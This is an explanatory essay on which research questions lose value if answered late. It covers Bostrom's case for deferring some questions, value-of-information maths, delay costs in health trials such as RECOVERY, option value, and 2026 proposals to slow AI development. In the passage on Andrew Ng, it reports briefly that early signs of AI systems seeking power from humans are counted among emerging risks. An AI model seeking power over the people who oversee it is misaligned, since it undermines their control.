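# Which research questions lose value if answered later, and how to prioritise them

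## What it means for a question to be time-sensitive

A research question is time-sensitive if its answer loses much of its value by arriving later, and deferrable if it loses little. Even an important question can be deferrable. Funders, institutes and students choosing a thesis all have to decide which questions can wait when they have more questions than time. The explicit debate about how to decide this comes mostly from macrostrategy, the study of which present actions most affect the long-term future of civilisation. Timing particularly matters to researchers in that field because AI may soon help answer some of their questions, while others concern events that may happen before that help arrives.

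Suppose two equally talented marine biologists study the animals on a stretch of deep seabed. One wants to know whether the animals recover after mining, and the other wants to know how they came to live there tens of millions of years ago. Their colleagues find the questions equally interesting, and each would take about two years to answer. In three years, a government will decide whether to license mining there for several decades, whereas no decision depends on the evolutionary history. If both projects are delayed by four years, readers of the evolutionary study will only have waited longer for it, but the mining study will come out three years after the government's decision, too late to inform it.

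Some of the mining study's value survives even then, since other governments have seabeds too and a licence may have a review clause. So time-sensitivity comes in degrees. Decision theorists measure the loss by the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if it is made with the answer than without it. Time-sensitivity also depends on when the decision will be made, as well as on the question itself. If the government put off its decision for thirty years, the mining question could wait with almost as little loss as the other question.

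### Bostrom's argument

The best-known argument for sorting questions this way is in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that would far outperform people at intellectual work. Bostrom starts from the claim that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. The discoverer therefore contributes only the value of having the information sooner, which may be much less than the value of the information itself.

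Bostrom introduces the point with a colleague's joke that winning the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important but didn't do it. Bostrom calls this harsh but thinks there is some truth in it. If somebody else would soon have proved the theorem, the medallist only made it available a little earlier, and that gain should be compared with what else someone of that ability could have done in the same years.

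The account also covers discoveries that nobody else would ever have made. If a linguist hadn't recorded the last speakers of a language, for example, nobody would have done so later. The later date is then "never", and the linguist gets credit for the whole value of the record.

For many problems in pure mathematics and philosophy, finding a solution sooner has little value. Bostrom allows an exception for solutions that people use at once, either in practice or as a foundation for further theory. In the theoretical case, he adds, an early solution matters only if the work built on it is both important and urgent.

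Then comes a forecast. Superintelligent machines, or even moderately enhanced humans, would be better than present thinkers at answering fundamental questions in science and philosophy. This does a different job from the claim that early answers are worth little. If early answers are worth little and nothing else is true, then the evolutionary biologist should merely go second; the work costs the same whenever somebody does it. If later minds are also better, the work gets cheaper by waiting, and there is a reason to leave it alone for now even when the desk is otherwise clear. (Whether philosophy in particular can be postponed like this is a disputed matter, because some philosophical answers may be needed before the better minds arrive.)

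What people do in the meantime partly determines whether those better minds ever arrive and whether they are any use to us. So Bostrom recommends "deferred gratification", which means leaving some of the eternal questions to more competent successors and working now to make such successors more likely. Other writers call leaving a question for later "punting" it, as in the forum post *Which questions can't we punt*. The problems to work on now are those humanity needs to solve before an intelligence explosion, a possible period in which AI systems speed up AI research and technological progress becomes very fast.

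This is milder career advice than it sounds. Bostrom says in his endnotes that he isn't telling everyone to abandon pure mathematics or philosophy, and that these pursuits are not especially wasteful by the standards of academia or of society at large. Research can also entertain, educate or accredit the people who do it, and he thinks the world would arguably be less glorious if nobody studied metaphysics or string theory. He suggests only that, at the margin, some of the best minds might want to switch. One participant in *Superintelligence 29*, the last session of an online reading group on the book, asked whether the violinists on the Titanic should have stopped playing and tried to save more lives, and Bostrom would presumably say that some of them should have.

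He doesn't treat urgency as sufficient, either. Solving a problem can do harm, as when a technical advance hastens powerful AI more than it improves the methods of controlling it. He therefore prefers problems whose solutions would help in a wide range of scenarios, and on which a little extra effort makes a noticeable difference. The two activities that best meet these criteria are building a community of people and donors who take the long-term future seriously, and strategic analysis, by which he means the search for crucial considerations. These are ideas that could overturn one's view of what to do, for instance by showing that a favoured action does harm.

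Bostrom calls strategic analysis urgent because early gains may compound, with each insight helping to direct later efforts. Unlike with the mining study, no minister is waiting for it on a given date. His chapter therefore applies "urgent" both to answers needed before a particular event and to answers that start bringing benefits as soon as they arrive. Delay can reduce the value of either kind, suddenly in the first case and gradually in the second.

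### Who would have answered it, and when

Everything so far turns on a date that nobody can look up: the counterfactual date, at which somebody would have answered the question anyway.

In the seabed example, the biologist can deliver in two years and the government decides in three. If nobody else would have the answer for six years, her work gets it to the minister in time. If a rival group would publish the same result in two and a half years, her work makes the answer available six months earlier but doesn't affect the licence. For her work to affect the decision, the deadline has to fall after she finishes and before the rivals do, so a deadline alone isn't enough.

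The effective deadline is also earlier than the official one, because ministries need time to check a finding and redraft a licence. This time between having an answer and being able to act on it is the lead time. If it is nine months, the answer must arrive within two and a quarter years, so the rivals at two and a half years are too late and her two-year project matters after all. Small changes in dates can reverse the verdict on a project, and we can estimate counterfactual dates only roughly, so we have reason to be modest about such verdicts.

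A closely related idea is replaceability, the question of who would otherwise have done the work. *Superintelligence 29* describes it as a rearrangement of people across problems and times. If a mathematician solves a problem this year, the person who would have solved it later can work on something else, which a third person might otherwise have done, and so on. On this view, the medallist in Bostrom's joke may deserve a bit more credit, because the theorem arrived early and a talented rival had two years for other work. How much more depends on what the rival does with that time, and nobody can trace the chain very far.

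The people who would otherwise answer a question may not be in the field yet. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* applies this to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. If AI improves slowly as it becomes dangerous, many alignment problems will show up first in weaker systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and industry will put many people to work on them. Today's researchers then do best to look for the parts of the problem that this later, larger workforce won't handle by default. If AI improves very fast, they can't count on that workforce, and alignment is more like an ordinary research field, where people who want a problem solved try to solve it. The same question can therefore have an early counterfactual date if AI improves slowly, but one that is far too late if AI improves very fast.

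### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

People who compare causes or research topics commonly ask how important, neglected and tractable a problem is (tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring). Time-sensitivity is separate from all three, though easily confused with them.

Time-sensitivity is most often confused with importance. The fundamental nature of reality is about as important as a subject can be, at least if one cares about knowledge for its own sake, but no decision depends on understanding it soon. If a ship launches on Friday, the question of what to call it is very time-sensitive because the name is needed by then, even though the choice hardly matters.

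A neglected question isn't necessarily time-sensitive. *Macrostrategy research*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy work relating to AI, but says that many macrostrategy questions probably aren't the most urgent ones for humanity to answer. It still recommends that some people work on them, because nobody really knows which risks will turn out to be urgent. Conversely, a vaccine question in the middle of an epidemic is extremely time-sensitive, even though thousands of people may be working on it. Neglectedness does affect the counterfactual date, because a question that few people work on will probably go unanswered for a long time unless somebody new takes it up.

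Bostrom illustrates tractability with the goal of making people kinder. He considers this goal important, urgent and safe to pursue, but doubts that extra effort would achieve much without a breakthrough idea about how to do it. He has the same doubt about a few more people working for world peace.

Of the three, tractability is the most likely to change while a question goes unanswered. 80,000 Hours thinks AI tools may make macrostrategy easier, although it warns against relying on this happening soon. A question that is hard today because the tools are missing, or because its subject doesn't exist yet, may be easy in ten years. This can be a reason to wait even when the stakes are enormous.

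### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted version of this point comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu. In a 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Pollution there might be killing people centuries from now, and would then be a pressing issue, but working on it today isn't productive. Evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off, he thought, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". In a written answer republished by HuffPost, he added that we haven't even landed on Mars yet.

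Ng says that the problem is far off and that nobody can do useful work on it now, though he does not deny that it would be important if it came. He treats the distance as the reason nobody can do useful work, but how far off a problem is doesn't determine whether people can work on it now. Engineers do useful work today on keeping nuclear waste safe for thousands of years, while nobody knows how to begin on plenty of problems due next month.

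Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has replied to the comparison more than once. In conference slides from January 2017, he addressed distance in time by recalling that Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This anecdote shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about how far off something is, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

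Russell's argument about preparation is better. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he says that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because we couldn't know beforehand how long the work would take. Russell also thinks Ng's Mars analogy is wrong. Because companies and governments are already investing heavily in more capable AI, he thinks a closer comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

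The asteroid example answers Ng's complaint about distance but only partly answers his other one, since with an asteroid we at least know roughly what to build. A participant in *Superintelligence 29* addressed that other complaint more directly. They found Ng's position somewhat reasonable for technical work, because human-level AI would probably need ideas that nobody had yet, but asked when the problem was supposed to change from one we can't make progress on into one we can. We would notice overpopulation on Mars, but we might not notice when work on dangerous AI becomes possible, and by then it might be too late for the work to help.

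Ng repeated the comparison at Stanford in 2017, and in a later interview listed by OODA Loop he still called warnings of extinction overblown. He may be right about that, but his timescale of centuries looks too long. 80,000 Hours now counts sophisticated AI-run cyberattacks, and early signs that AI systems might seek power from humans, among the risks that seem to be starting to materialise.

The principle behind the comparison is sounder than the example, because some questions do come too early. If the camera that could film the seabed animals will not exist for five years, the biologist cannot meet a three-year deadline by filming them. She might instead help to build the camera sooner or look for a cruder method that works now, and much early work on distant problems is of this sort. The reader who answered Ng also suggested that researchers who think it is too soon should name in advance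 the sign that would change their minds, such as an AI system passing some test of human-like performance, or experts predicting human-level AI within a stated number of years. This is easy to do, but the sign has to come early enough to leave time for the work, and the people choosing it don't yet know how long the work will take.

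## How the value of an answer changes with its date

To measure how much value an answer loses by coming late, we first need to know what it would have been worth on time. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) developed a measure for people who can pay for a test or survey before deciding. In each possible case, the value of knowing the truth is the payoff from the option one would choose if one knew it, minus the payoff from the option that looks best on present knowledge. The average of these values, weighted by the probability of each case, is the expected value of perfect information.

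Suppose option A yields 100 in state one and nothing in state two, while option B yields 40 in either state. State one has a probability of 0.6. Someone who must choose without knowing the state takes A, which yields 60 on average. Someone who learns the state before choosing takes A in state one and B in state two, which yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 on average, so the answer is worth 76 − 60 = 16.

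If u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in state s, the expected value of perfect information is E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)]. The first term is the expected payoff from choosing the best option after learning the state, and the second is the highest expected payoff from choosing before learning it.

All 16 units come from state two, where the answer raises the chooser's payoff from 0 to 40. That state has a probability of 0.4. In state one, the answer only confirms the choice of A, which the chooser would have made anyway.

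So an answer that could not change the choice is worth nothing. If A paid 45 in state two, it would beat B in both states, and finding out which state holds would be worth nothing, even though the chooser would be just as uncertain as before. Higher stakes don't necessarily make the answer worth more. If A paid 1,000 in state one instead of 100, the answer would still be worth exactly 16, because it would still only save the chooser from taking A in state two. The answer is worth more when the choice is closer. At a probability of 0.9 for state one it is worth 4, and at 0.4, where A and B are equally good on average, it is worth 24. The answer to a research question may therefore be worth little to anybody making a decision even if its subject is important and poorly understood, which are reasons people often give to defend a project.

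### Imperfect answers

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study of the same problem identifies the state correctly 80% of the time, whichever state holds. If the study indicates state one, the probability of state one rises to about 0.86 and the chooser sticks with A. If it indicates state two, the probability of state one falls to about 0.27, A is worth only 27, and the chooser switches to B. The chooser's expected value, averaged over both results, is now 65.6, so the study is worth 5.6. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this quantity the expected value of sample information.

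A study that is right 80% of the time is worth about a third as much as a perfect answer, and one that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing. The less accurate study is still informative, but it doesn't change the choice, because even when it points to state two, A is worth about 45 and is still the better option.

The value of a study can never exceed that of a perfect answer. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove this using the loss that remains after the study, which is how much worse the chooser can still expect to do than somebody who knows the truth. This loss equals the value of perfect information minus the value of the study, here 16 − 5.6 = 10.4, and it can't be negative. The net gain from a study is its value minus its cost, so at a price of 6 this one isn't worth doing. The units need not be money, and Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest patients cured or hours spent on research.

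### Four ways of losing value

Neither measure accounts for when the answer arrives. Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012), in *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, point out that the standard calculation assumes the new information is available instantly, although all research takes time. To include time, let V(t) be the value of an answer that arrives t years from now. The loss from delay is then how much V falls for each year that t increases. Some applied work already includes a term for delay. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which deals with testing chemicals for toxicity, includes an expected value for "delayed sample information" because regulators have to put off their decision while a test runs.

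How V falls depends on how people will use the answer. If the answer informs a single decision with a fixed date, like the seabed licence, V stays constant until the minister can no longer act on the answer, then drops to zero.

When people make the same decision repeatedly, V declines steadily. For example, doctors choose a treatment for each new patient, and an answer can't help the patients they treated before it arrived.

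V may also stay constant over the period that matters to anyone planning research now. If engineers will seal a nuclear waste store in 2090, an answer about the best sealant is as useful in 2045 as in 2035. V is constant over those years only because the deadline is so distant. For the seabed evolution study, V is constant because the value of information is zero at every date. Anyone who values that knowledge for its own sake has to add that value separately.

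In the remaining shape, value falls fastest at the beginning. This happens when later work builds on the answer, which is the case Bostrom had in mind when he called strategic analysis urgent. Suppose a new measurement method helps one project in its first year of use, two in its second, and so on up to ten in its tenth, after which something better replaces it. An immediate answer then helps 55 projects. If the method arrives a year late but becomes obsolete on the same date, it has only nine years of use and helps 45. The first year of delay therefore removes the tenth and most productive year of use, which would have helped ten projects, while the tenth year of delay removes a year that would have helped only one.

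The table sets the four side by side, with the value of an immediate answer as 100.

| Use of the answer | Now | 1 year late | 2 years late | 5 years late | 10 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, in three years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A repeated decision, for ten years | 100 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| A decision several decades away | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Later work builds on it, for ten years | 100 | 82 | 65 | 27 | 0 |

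These curves are idealised, and real questions often mix them. The mining study, for instance, was still of some value to other governments after the licence was granted, so its curve drops sharply and then declines slowly from a lower level.

Urgency therefore depends on how far V falls, whatever its size. Compare an answer worth £5 million at any time in the next decade with one worth £200,000 that becomes useless at the end of this year. Postponing the £5 million question by a year loses nothing, while postponing the £200,000 question loses all of it. A researcher who can answer one this year and the other next year should start with the smaller one and collect the value of both. (Ordering a longer list also requires knowing how long each project takes.)

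The loss also depends on how long the delay is. Ignoring lead time, the mining study could start a year late without losing value, but not two years late. A single figure for the value lost per year of delay is misleading in such a case, and it is better to ask what will be lost if the project waits until someone is next free to do it. Once the date has passed, the question is no longer urgent, even if everyone regrets not having answered it.

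### Patients still to be treated

Health economists have studied the steady decline most closely, because health services must decide on incomplete evidence whether to pay for new treatments. The usual method multiplies the value of the information for one patient by the number of patients whose treatment it could still affect.

Suppose an answer is worth £50 per patient, 10,000 people develop the disease each year, and something will replace the treatment in ten years. An immediate answer is worth £50 × 10,000 × 10, or £5 million. An answer after t years is worth £50 × 10,000 × (10 − t), so each year of delay costs £0.5 million.

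This assumes that the treatment will be replaced on a fixed date. If its ten years of use began whenever the answer arrived, the same £5 million would come later, and the loss would depend only on how much less one values later benefits. Economists usually discount later benefits. With a fixed replacement date and a discount rate of 3.5% a year, counting each year's benefit at the end of the year, an immediate answer is worth about £4.2 million. The first year of delay costs about £480,000 and the tenth about £350,000.

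Published examples work the same way. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluates a programme encouraging new university students to live more healthily. Perfect information about whether to develop and run it was worth about £39 a student, or £18.3 million in the first year for the 464,891 people who started university in the UK in 2012. Perfect information about the separate decision to roll the programme out was worth only £1.71 a student.

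The least certain number in such calculations is usually the period of use, because nobody knows when a better treatment will appear. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, on a way of managing patients during major surgery, assumes five years. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* assumes ten. In the example above, moving from ten years to five would halve the total value of the answer, but a year of delay would still cost £0.5 million, because the answer would still come too late for one year's patients. The cost of delay, which is what matters for judging urgency, can therefore be easier to estimate than the total value.

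Patients fall ill while research goes on. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) argues that the number of patients who could benefit from a trial's result should exclude both the trial's participants and everyone treated outside it before the result is available. Health economists used to exclude only the participants. Part of the wait is the time needed to follow the last patient and analyse the data, which doesn't depend on the size of the trial. The rest is recruitment time, which grows with the size of the trial if it enrols patients more slowly than they fall ill.

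Suppose a trial for the same disease needs 4,000 patients, can recruit 2,000 a year, and then needs another year for follow-up and analysis. The old calculation leaves 96,000 patients to benefit, worth £4.8 million. But 30,000 people develop the disease during the three years the trial takes, so only 70,000 are left and the result is worth £3.5 million. A trial of half the size would report a year earlier and leave 80,000. Its answer would be less reliable, but it would still be the better choice on this count if that answer was worth more than £43.75 a patient, compared with £50 for the larger trial. Eckermann and Willan's result is generally similar, in that accounting for time makes trials worth less, fewer of them worth running, and the best ones smaller.

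Hall and colleagues add that nobody knows in advance when a trial will report. Their example is a hypothetical trial of the drug bevacizumab in 2,000 women with a type of early breast cancer, which can report only after 388 relapses or deaths. The better the drug works, the longer this takes, and the trial might not report within the drug's useful life. When they allow for all this, the value of the trial is below the conventional figure wherever it is positive. It is sometimes negative, because some patients receive the worse treatment for a result that wouldn't change the decision. They based the drug's effect in the model on discussions with clinicians, so the example demonstrates a method and shouldn't be used to judge bevacizumab. They also point out that the conventional figure measures what we lose today by not knowing the answer, whereas a funder wants to know what it would gain by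 paying for an answer that comes later.

A health service does not have to withhold a treatment while it waits. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *The option value of delay in health technology assessment*, compare adopting the treatment without a trial, running a trial first, and adopting the treatment while running a trial. Running the trial first costs the patients who go without the treatment in the meantime. Adopting it at once avoids that cost, but then the health service may have to pay to reverse its decision. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, had already found that such costs reduce the value of information. In the 100/40 example, if somebody who has already taken A must pay 10 to switch to B, the answer is worth 12 instead of 16, and if switching costs 40 or more it is worth nothing. (Choices that cannot be reversed at all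 raise further problems, which belong with the discussion of deadlines.)

### The RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, illustrates these quantities. Among other drugs, it tested dexamethasone, a widely available steroid that reduces inflammation. *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention initially advised against such steroids, based on evidence from the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Doctors following that advice would have withheld the drug, so a favourable result could change how they treated patients.

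The trial ran in 176 National Health Service organisations and randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes the design as open-label, meaning doctors and patients knew who was getting which treatment, and adaptive, meaning the investigators could change the list of drugs as evidence came in. An independent committee reviewed the interim results.

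*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) reports that recruitment began nine days after the investigators submitted their protocol. The first patients joined on 19 March 2020, and 132 hospitals were taking part by 3 April. The dexamethasone comparison stopped recruiting on 8 June, and the results came out on 16 June. In that comparison, 2,104 patients received 6 mg of dexamethasone a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 received usual care (*Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*).

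*Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that 22.9% of the dexamethasone group died within 28 days, against 25.7% of the usual-care group. The benefit was much larger for the sickest patients, those on mechanical ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it, according to *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* reports that the drug cut the risk of death by about 18% (confidence interval 6% to 28%) among patients who received oxygen without a ventilator. Patients who needed no oxygen didn't benefit, and 17.8% of them died on the drug against 14% without it.

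Six other randomised trials found no difference in mortality with steroids. A meta-analysis found lower mortality, but that finding depended heavily on RECOVERY, and investigators stopped their other steroid trials after RECOVERY's results were published. Nobody can therefore tell when another trial would have established the benefit, and the estimates of lives saved below all compare using dexamethasone with not using it, rather than with discovering its benefit later.

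Knowlson and Torgerson estimated the effect of the announcement in its first month. About 6,980 people entered UK hospitals with Covid-19 between 16 June and 15 July. Applying the trial's results to those who could take the drug, they estimated 1,230 deaths with dexamethasone and 1,490 without it, a difference of 260. The journal article did not appear until 17 July, so by their estimate roughly 260 more people would have died if nobody had been told the results before then. They assumed that every hospital changed its practice immediately, which probably makes their estimate too high. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* concludes that doctors took up trial findings slowly and incompletely.

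They also calculated that if the trial had recruited half of all eligible patients instead of about 15%, recruitment could have finished by 1 April and the results could have come out on 9 April, saving about 2,880 lives by 15 July. This is too optimistic, because on 9 April the first patients had been in the trial for only three weeks, so nobody could yet have measured deaths within 28 days. The estimate also counts about 260 lives twice, because it includes the month after 16 June, when doctors already had the real results. Still, even with a more realistic date in late April or May, the exact week would have determined whether tens of thousands of patients could benefit from the result.

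By their figures, UK hospitals admitted nearly 2,900 Covid-19 patients a day between 1 and 9 April. At their estimated benefit of about 3.7 lives saved for every 100 admissions, each day without the answer meant a little over 100 avoidable deaths. In the month after the announcement, hospitals admitted about 230 patients a day, and a day's delay would have meant about nine such deaths. The steady decline in the population formula therefore holds only when patients arrive at a steady rate. In an epidemic, the number of lives lost to delay rises and falls with the number of new cases, so a week of paperwork can lead to ten times as many deaths in one month as in another.

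In *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19*, Águas, Mahdi and colleagues (2021) projected that dexamethasone could save about 12,000 lives in the UK between July and December 2020, with a range of 4,250 to 27,000. Their group included Peter Horby and Martin Landray, who had announced the trial's results. These figures are forecasts, not a count of survivors, and they depend on the assumption that the virus would reach between 5% and 15% of the population.

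They projected that dexamethasone would save 650,000 lives worldwide if it worked equally well for patients who needed oxygen but couldn't get it, and 390,000 if it did nothing for them. They called for trials in poorer countries to find out. The value of such a trial depends on whether its result would change what doctors do, so it can't be taken as the difference of 260,000 lives. If doctors in those countries would have given the drug anyway, since it was cheap and might help, learning that it worked would not have changed how they treated patients. The trial would have been most valuable if there was a real chance that the drug harmed these patients and that doctors would stop using it once they knew.

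## Decisions that close: deadlines, irreversible choices and precedents

An answer usually loses value because somebody has already made a choice that is hard to undo. In the 100/40 example, the answer was worth 16 before the choice, but only 12 to somebody who had already taken A and would have to pay 10 to switch to B.

If reversing the choice loses c units, where c is at most 40, the answer is worth 0.4 × (40 − c) after the choice, because state two has a probability of 0.4 and switching in that state gains a net 40 − c. Missing the deadline therefore loses 0.4 × c, which is 4 units if c is 10 and all 16 if c is 40 or nobody can undo the choice. So a deadline matters only to the extent that the decision is hard to undo. A committee that can change its mind at next month's meeting hardly has a deadline.

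Lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change, begins when the people able to undo a choice would lose more than they gained by undoing it. Those losses usually grow with time. If engineers drain a marsh and regret it a year later, they can block the ditches again. After thirty years there are houses on the land, and the residents can vote against restoring the marsh. In the seabed case, a government that withdrew the licence in its first month might only have to compensate the mining company. Once the company has mined the site, no payment will bring back animals that can't recover. A study published after the first month but before the site was mined would still have some value.

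### Deadlines nobody knows

The minister in the seabed example was going to decide in exactly three years, but few real deadlines are so definite. If a late answer is worthless, we should multiply the answer's value by the chance that it comes in time, meaning that the deadline falls after the answer has arrived and the lead time has passed.

Suppose a decision has a 10% chance of closing in each year it remains open, and people need two years to act on an answer. An answer today is in time if the decision stays open for two years, which has a probability of 0.9², or 81%. An answer in three years is in time only if the decision stays open for five years, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the 100/40 example, the answer would be worth about 13 today and 9.4 in three years.

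A decision like this stays open for ten years on average. If everybody knew it would close in exactly ten years, taking three years to answer the question would lose nothing. If the closing date is unknown, even a short delay risks an answer that comes too late, although the average is still ten years.

The table gives the percentage of its full value that an answer keeps, with a lead time of two years.

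| Chance of closing each year | Answer now | Answer in three years | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| 10% | 81 | 59 | 22 |
| 30% | 49 | 17 | 32 |
| 60% | 16 | 1 | 15 |

Waiting loses the most value when the yearly chance that the decision will close is moderately high. At 60%, the answer will probably be too late even if it arrives today, so waiting loses less.

AI policy researchers were debating a similar question in late 2026. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that some people in AI safety had given up on policy, which they think is premature. Those people had given up because AI might soon be able to train more powerful successors without human help, on some estimates by summer 2027. They are effectively putting themselves in the bottom row of the table. Even if they are right about the date, they still have to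 ask whether every use of an answer needs the same lead time.

Laws take a long time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes political institutions as slow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that, because laws take time, companies should agree on voluntary standards in parallel. A research answer that comes too late to inform a law may still inform a company's testing rules, although such rules bind fewer people.

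Shortening the lead time by a year is worth as much as finishing the research a year sooner, and it may be easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions that a key US regulatory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine was held almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason was a rule that such meetings need at least 15 days' public notice. Faster laboratory work would not have shortened that wait.

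These figures assume that an answer is worthless once the decision has closed. If reversing the decision costs only 10 in the 100/40 example, an answer today keeps 95% of its value and an answer in three years keeps 90%, so the loss from waiting falls from 22 percentage points to about 5. An uncertain deadline and a high reversal cost together make a question urgent, but either one alone adds little urgency.

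### Waiting to decide

Sometimes the people making a decision can also choose when to make it. Environmental economists have worked out what that freedom is worth.

Suppose a government can develop a wild site or preserve it, over two periods. Development pays 10 in each period, and nobody can undo it. Preservation pays 5 in the first period. In the second it pays either 0 or 30, with equal chance, perhaps depending on whether a plant that grows there yields a medicine. The government can still develop a preserved site in the second period.

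If the government will learn nothing about the plant before the second period, its best plan is worth 20. Developing the site at once is worth 20, and so, on average, is preserving it throughout (5 + 15), while preserving it first and developing it later is worth only 15. If the government will learn by the second period whether the plant is valuable, it can preserve the site now and develop it later only if the plant is useless. That plan is worth 5 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 25 on average.

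The extra 5 is the quasi-option value of preserving the site, which is the value added by keeping a choice open when one expects to learn more before having to decide. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The economist Claude Henry also introduced it that year. The extra value doesn't depend on the government being cautious, since every figure above is a plain average.

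The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the government learned nothing in the meantime, it would gain nothing by waiting. It would also have no reason to wait if it could restore the site for free, because it could develop now, collect 10, and restore the site later if the plant proved valuable.

Even when all three conditions hold, waiting can be wrong. Suppose development pays 11 a period. A government that ignores future learning will develop at once for 22, because preserving without learning is worth only 20. Preserving and then learning is worth 25.5, so the government loses 3.5 by developing. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the site is preserved, which is 25.5 − 20 = 5.5. The Dixit-Pindyck option value,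 used by investment economists, is the net gain from preserving, which is 25.5 − 22 = 3.5. Once development pays more than about 13.3 a period, the government should develop at once, even though the quasi-option value is still positive. People who cite quasi-option value to defend delay sometimes leave out the comparison with developing at once.

Postponing a decision can also reduce the need to hurry the research. In the original version, where development pays 10, a government that knew from the start whether the plant was valuable would develop at once if it were useless, for 20, and preserve the site throughout if it were valuable, for 35. It could therefore expect 27.5, which is 7.5 more than if it decided without knowing. But if it preserves the site for one period while the research runs at its normal speed, it can already expect 25, so rushing the research would add only 2.5.

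So anyone about to pay to speed up an urgent study could first ask whether postponing the decision would be cheaper. The minister might put off the seabed licence for a year, or license a small area first. (Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the theory's standard conclusions need modifying when development isn't all or nothing.) Postponement also gives more time to every study bearing on the decision, whereas hurrying one study helps only that one. However, researchers rarely control the date.

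### Calls to slow AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, because these tools don't yet exist. Developing them will take time. Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher, commented that people must build the tools before they need them.

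Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing AI progress itself. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He says the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Learning about the dangers of capable AI from the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal.

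This is the OECD's third condition applied to AI. On Amodei's account, the decision in 2023 was uncertain and perhaps irreversible, but waiting offered little chance to learn. The argument is good, but it assumes that early alignment work depended on having capable models to experiment on, and some of that work was theoretical.

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many more diseases. In the site example, preservation yields 5 instead of 10 in the first period, a loss the government can accept. If people die in the first period because of the delay, postponement is partly irreversible too, and we need to compare the irreversible losses from acting and from waiting instead of assuming that delay is the cautious choice.

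One country may not be able to move the deadline alone. If the US slows down and China doesn't, the deadline may simply become the date when Chinese developers reach the same point. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. A slower leader gives its followers less to copy, so the article concludes that limits on American developers would erase much of the US lead but probably not all of it. These are one analyst's estimates, and how far the US could move the deadline by itself depends heavily on them.

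The delays proposed or adopted by late 2026 were short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that included limits on how fast AI systems could improve their successors, but rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that the proposals included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If a decision has a 10% chance of closing each year, six more weeks raise the chance that an answer due in three years arrives in time from 59% to just under 60%. Six weeks makes very little difference to research that takes years, but may be plenty of time to fix a known security problem.

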